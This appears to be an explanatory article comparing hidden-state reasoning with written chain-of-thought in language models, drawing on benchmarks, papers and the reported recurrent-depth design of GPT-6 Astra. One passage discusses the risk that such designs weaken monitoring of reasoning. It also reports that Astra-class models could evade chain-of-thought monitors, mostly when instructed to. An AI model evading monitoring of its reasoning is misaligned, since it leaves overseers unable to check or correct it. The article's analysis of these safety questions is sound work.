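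The comparison at eight steps puts written reasoning at a disadvantage, because the model had to skip most of the steps in the full procedure. With 64 steps, the model that reasoned in writing matched or outperformed the looped model on every task except arithmetic.

Written reasoning has an advantage when a problem calls for random sampling. Suppose a model has to estimate how many of a million possible settings meet a list of conditions. It can test a thousand at random. If 30 meet them, it can estimate that about 30,000 of the million do. A language model can make these random choices as it writes, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. But the hidden-state steps that Xu and Sato analyse always produce the same result from the same input.

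Written reasoning can provably approximate certain counts that some forms of hidden-state reasoning cannot, assuming that random methods are more powerful than deterministic ones for problems of this kind. In experiments, a looped model asked to produce random colourings of a network kept returning to a small group of them, while written reasoning covered the possibilities more evenly.

This advantage comes from randomness rather than words, and hidden-state reasoning can be random too. For example, Grau García and colleagues' model can draw its final vectors at random from a learned range. A looped model that also writes text can use both methods.

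### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The question became a practical one on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the model's development. Fortune (2026) explains that the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of advanced models. But it also moves part of the reasoning out of natural language, which developers can monitor. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

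OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied a few hours later. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" and said the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's statement.

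OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4 or Astra. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but only to illustrate the argument. With those figures, Astra could do as many steps in a pass as an ordinary 180-layer transformer, and such a transformer would probably have caused little alarm.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, similarly argues that reusing layers does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. The model may need to write less, but he says making a model larger has the same effect. He also thinks The Information may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one.

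Some critics were not satisfied. They think a company should take no step that weakens its ability to monitor a model's reasoning, because even a small one makes it easier for competitors to go further.

Doubling a model's depth may also more than double the reasoning it can do without writing. In the experiments by He and colleagues, increasing the number of layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of rearrangements a network could follow in one pass. Those networks were tiny, so the ratio may not apply to Astra. In the quoted statement, Pachocki doesn't specify how OpenAI counts depth, or whether Astra's early loops can read what its later loops stored at previous tokens.

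OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra still needs to write out its reasoning on harder tasks. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to try. It saw no sign that they hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes the new models as very token-efficient, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. More computation per token could explain this, but so could training that discourages long answers.

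### Why models may keep using words

A hidden state can carry far more information than a token, and LOTUS shows that reasoning in hidden states can save time. Words have other advantages, which matter most when a model is learning.

The most important obstacle is the lack of examples to learn from. People have written down many solutions to problems, but nobody has a comparable collection of useful hidden states. Coconut, LOTUS and the programming model all learned from written reasoning. Zhou and Lu conjecture that a model with many loops per token would have difficulty learning what to do in the intermediate loops, because predicting the next token gives no direct guidance on them. The experiment by Sesodia and colleagues is a partial counterexample, since their network found the intermediate steps on its own. But its task was following links, which repeats one simple operation many times,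 and most reasoning is more varied.

Words also make training faster. A transformer can train on all 1,000 tokens of a written solution in one parallel pass, because the whole solution is available from the start. A model like Coconut must compute each hidden state before the next, so 1,000 of them would take 1,001 passes in sequence. LOTUS avoids most of this delay by updating all its positions together, but only because it needs few loops. Words have less of an advantage in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its written reasoning one token at a time anyway.

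A person or a program can also check a written step, correct it and use the correction in training. LOTUS allows this to some extent, because its hidden states mostly decode into the expected tokens. But Fan and colleagues kept training those states to match written solutions. If training rewarded only the answer, the states might drift away from such solutions, and no ordinary text would show the change.

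The case for hidden states is strongest where quick responses matter, as in a robot or a spoken conversation, and weaker where the aim is to save computation. Grau García and colleagues cut the reasoning delay by a factor of 42, but their system's total output per second rose by only 9.2 per cent. Loops also require computation, and Astral Codex Ten notes that a user with a fixed budget has to choose between more processing per token and more tokens.

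Developers can also combine the two by letting a model compute more between words. The model could then keep routine steps in hidden states and write down the results it will need later. If four loops per token cut a chain of thought from 1,000 tokens to 250, as they do in Zhou and Lu's construction, the remaining 250 could still be in English.

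## Is reasoning in words a reliable route to more capable systems?

Language models can complete much longer tasks when they write out their reasoning, and the gains now extend well beyond mathematics. But each increase in thinking tends to help less than the last, and on some questions a longer chain of thought makes the answer worse. Much of the progress in 2026 seems to have come from better base models.

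To be a reliable route to more capable systems, reasoning in words would have to help on many kinds of task, and more of it would have to bring better results. The gains would also have to hold when someone needs the right answer nearly every time, at an acceptable cost. A record score can't show that these conditions are met. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reasoning model may score well because it reasons well, because its training data resembled the test, or because it was allowed to write more. The best evidence therefore comes from changing how much a single model thinks while keeping everything else the same.

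### Beyond mathematics

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 language models on 20 sets of questions and found that written reasoning gave large improvements over immediate answers mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps, which software designed for such problems did better than the models.

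That pattern makes sense if written steps mainly store intermediate results, because a question about a single fact has none to store. But the study tested models built before lengthy reward training became common, and such training can change which tasks benefit from written steps.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning in words helped an audio model once training had taught the model to use it. Longer reasoning sharply reduced an untrained model's accuracy and did not clearly help a model with standard reward training. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning process itself, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or a sentence or two.

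There is less evidence about robots. Salla and Stepputtis trained agents on tasks that included robot control. Extra thinking helped these agents on only some tasks, and they did not think in words.

### One model at six levels of effort

The clearest recent comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games run by ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six settings of reasoning effort.

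ARC Prize connected Astra to the games in two ways. In the Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses conversations that grow too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: total cost |
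|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard setup, going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points on a task that involves much more than calculation. Maximum effort also cost about half as much as no reasoning. This may be because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves, and so fewer paid requests.

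With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored twice as high as it did at low effort, which is harder to explain. It may have put more of its thinking into its notes when it could not reason separately. Because Astra could write notes at every setting, the table shows the effect of extra reasoning between moves and doesn't compare thinking in words with thinking without them.

Astra wrote those notes in a useful shorthand. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. In another, it noted the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. The symbols keep their meanings across notes and combine into new plans, so the notes are language-like even though they are not English sentences.

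With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored almost perfectly at every setting. Even with reasoning off, its score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Since there is presumably little earlier reasoning to preserve in that case, better memory of what had happened in the game is a more likely cause than better thinking. The scores were so close to 100 per cent that extra effort could hardly improve them.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the model's reasoning between turns and condensing long conversations roughly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score. The model wrote fewer tokens and reasoned less before each action, probably because it no longer had to work out the same things again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet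 accepts such general settings if they are available to every customer and OpenAI did not develop them for the test.

A model may therefore score low on a long task because it lost access to its earlier conclusions, not because it reasoned badly. How useful written reasoning appears in a test can also depend on how much of it the software keeps.

### Paying for more thought

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model thinks for longer. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at both high and maximum effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, maximum effort raised the score from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent. On the public version of those puzzles, Opus 5 solved a couple at high effort that it failed at maximum.

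The gain from extra reasoning can also be small in professional work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, which is 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort its lead was 11.4 points, so reasoning beyond that level added only 1.7 points. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't include a run with reasoning off, so it's unclear how much reasoning up to medium effort contributed.

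A better model can make heavy thinking unnecessary, so someone with a fixed budget might do better with a stronger model that thinks less. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task on its main index at maximum effort, compared with $1.80 for the older Opus 4.8 and $1.53 for the smaller Sonnet 5. At somewhat lower effort, Opus 5 could beat both and cost less than either. Reasoning in hidden states instead of words could change this tradeoff by making each unit of thinking faster.

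### The puzzles where reasoning collapsed

The best-known argument against written reasoning as a general method is based on four puzzles. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Researchers can add disks to lengthen the solution by a known amount without changing the rules.

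In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned at length before answering. The two pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, of up to 64,000 tokens each.

On the smallest puzzles, models without extended thinking did as well as or better than models with it, and wrote less. Extended thinking helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model scored close to zero on the largest. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or on a puzzle about jumping checkers.

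Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections. First, long solutions risk exceeding the output limit, and some models had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Second, another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution for six or more pairs because the boat was too small. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

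The objection about the river puzzle is clearly right, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those versions, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the output limit does not explain the remaining failures. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues report that models typically made their first mistake on the disk puzzle at around move 40. The length of a solution might lead a model to stop early, but it would not explain an illegal move.

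Random choices of tokens don't fully explain the errors, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose its most likely token. With some randomness, it succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time at eight disks and never at nine.

Writing the program that Lawsen asked for doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself. Standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, so a model can write one from memory. This hardly matters to someone who just wants the puzzle solved, but it makes the program weak evidence that a chain of thought can carry out any long calculation, which theorems about transformers show is possible in principle.

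### Small mistakes over many steps

A model can understand a procedure and still make a mistake when repeating it a thousand times. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by removing other sources of error. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named the words one after another. The model only had to look up each number and add it to a running total.

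In one test, models had to report a running total after each word, without reasoning first. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake.

Part of the problem was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more errors later, even on steps they could otherwise do. They may have been continuing the pattern of errors, as their original training on text had taught them to. Larger models without reasoning had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not.

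Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one response. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without a chain of thought, while R1 completed more than 100 with one. GPT-5 with thinking completed over 2,100, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. This is some of the strongest evidence that written reasoning extends what a model can do, because the task needs no new ideas and the model already has all the facts.

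Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of why accuracy can appear to collapse. A model has to pay attention to the right few tokens among many similar ones. They suggest that slight inaccuracies in this attention add up as the task gets longer, until the total error is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the rate of small errors $r$ and the number of ways $q$ in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the probability of getting a task of length $c$ entirely right simplifies to

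$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98 per cent at a length of 50 to 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. The errors have the same cause at every length, even though the drop looks like a collapse on a graph.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three reasoning models, using eight tasks and 200,000 prompts. It fitted many of the results well, including some where the prompt supplied the procedure. It was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one, for which they propose additional causes. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.

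Accumulating errors can explain a failure on a 255-move tower better than a failure on a short puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. Lawsen emphasises that the tower needs almost no decision at each move, while other puzzles require a search among many options. On either explanation, a problem's difficulty for a model that reasons in words depends only partly on the number of steps.

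### Right half the time, or nearly always

Researchers often summarise a model's ability by the length of task it completes half the time. That is a low standard for most work. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the longest task a model can complete with probability $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent and it never corrects one:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

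| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore be valuable on a long one. But the tasks a given model can complete 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time, and the tasks it can complete 99 per cent of the time are about one-seventieth as long.

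Real gaps between time horizons at different success rates can be wider than the simple formula predicts. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon without a chain of thought is nearly 13 times as long at 50 per cent success as at 80 per cent. The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, but a model may reliably do one task that takes a person ten minutes and always fail another that takes just as long.

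Reasoning models don't fit the formula exactly either, since they can notice an error and go back. Going back could help most where the formula predicts the worst results, but only if the model recognises its mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues found that on the largest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often stuck with an early wrong solution.

Software around the model can correct errors instead. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asks a language model for each move separately, repeating the request until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes, $k$. It discards responses that show signs of error.

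A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose each response is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

$$\frac{1}{1+99^k}$$

With $k=4$, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about 1 in 96 million. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is about 1 per cent, and the system needs only about four responses per move. But if the model consistently misreads a certain position, its errors there are not independent, and more votes will confirm the wrong move.

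So a model whose own chain of thought fails at eight disks can be part of a system that solves twenty. But people designed the system to divide the puzzle into single moves. *LEAD* (2026), which studies similar methods, even puts the best solution strategy in the prompt. Many useful tasks have no obvious division into steps. Two good answers to an open question may also share few words, so the software can't choose an answer just by counting votes.

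### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A longer chain of thought can make a model's answers worse, so too little thinking is not the only source of error. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which this happens. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits it has, which is always two.

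Models that reasoned little or not at all were nearly always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent, and to about 80 per cent when the distraction was snippets of computer code. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details. They seemed to try to use everything in the prompt.

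In another task, models had to predict grades. When they reasoned for longer, some relied less on sensible initial assumptions and more on features that sounded relevant but were not. Adding a few examples to the prompt largely fixed this, presumably because the examples showed which features mattered.

Gema and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In some experiments, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In others, they collected five responses to the same question and compared the longer ones with the shorter. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as its reasoning got longer in the second kind of experiment, but not in the first. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the second kind of experiment does not show that length caused the errors.

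On the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini did better when the researchers asked for more reasoning. But when the models chose the length themselves, their longer responses were less accurate than their shorter ones. On the fruit question, Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning even when the researchers set the budget, which is stronger evidence of harm.

The researchers set out to find these tasks, and they found no such decline on standard sets of arithmetic problems. On the questions with code, OpenAI's o3 improved when asked to think more, while Opus 4 got worse. So longer reasoning can hurt, though not in general. The best amount depends on the question, and a model that always thinks as long as possible will waste money on easy questions and sometimes abandon a right answer.

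### More thinking or a better base model?

Even where written reasoning helps, it may not be the main reason newer models are more capable. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures offer a way to separate its contribution from that of other improvements, because they were measured on base models, before any reward training.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks later training and the move to reasoning models account for nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, because the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He makes an exception for GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5.

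The scores then began to fall quickly. OpenAI reports that its latest models are below 0.8, and links this to new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. It attributes the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that help with the research.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that better models have mattered more in 2026 than longer thinking. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, although both wrote out their reasoning. Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning off and 27.5 points more at maximum effort. Thinking therefore still made a large difference, but only to a model that could already do much of the task. The test conditions may not have been identical.

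Some of that 35 per cent may come from reward training for written reasoning rather than from the base model. Such training can also improve the answers a model gives with its reasoning switched off, much as Bai and colleagues' small network learned multiplication from written steps and then did it without them.

The log-perplexity figures have problems too. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the amount of test text is small. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Measures of AI models tend to improve over time, so two of them improving together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

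Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it is 0.5, a fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 removes 27 per cent of the avoidable error. If it is 0.7, the same fall removes 52 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum.

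A developer could settle much of this question with four models: an older base model, a newer one, and a copy of each trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems. It could test all four with and without reasoning, using the same total compute. If the newer base model gained more from reasoning than the older one, better text prediction and reasoning in words would be complementary, and it would make little sense to ask which of them drives progress.
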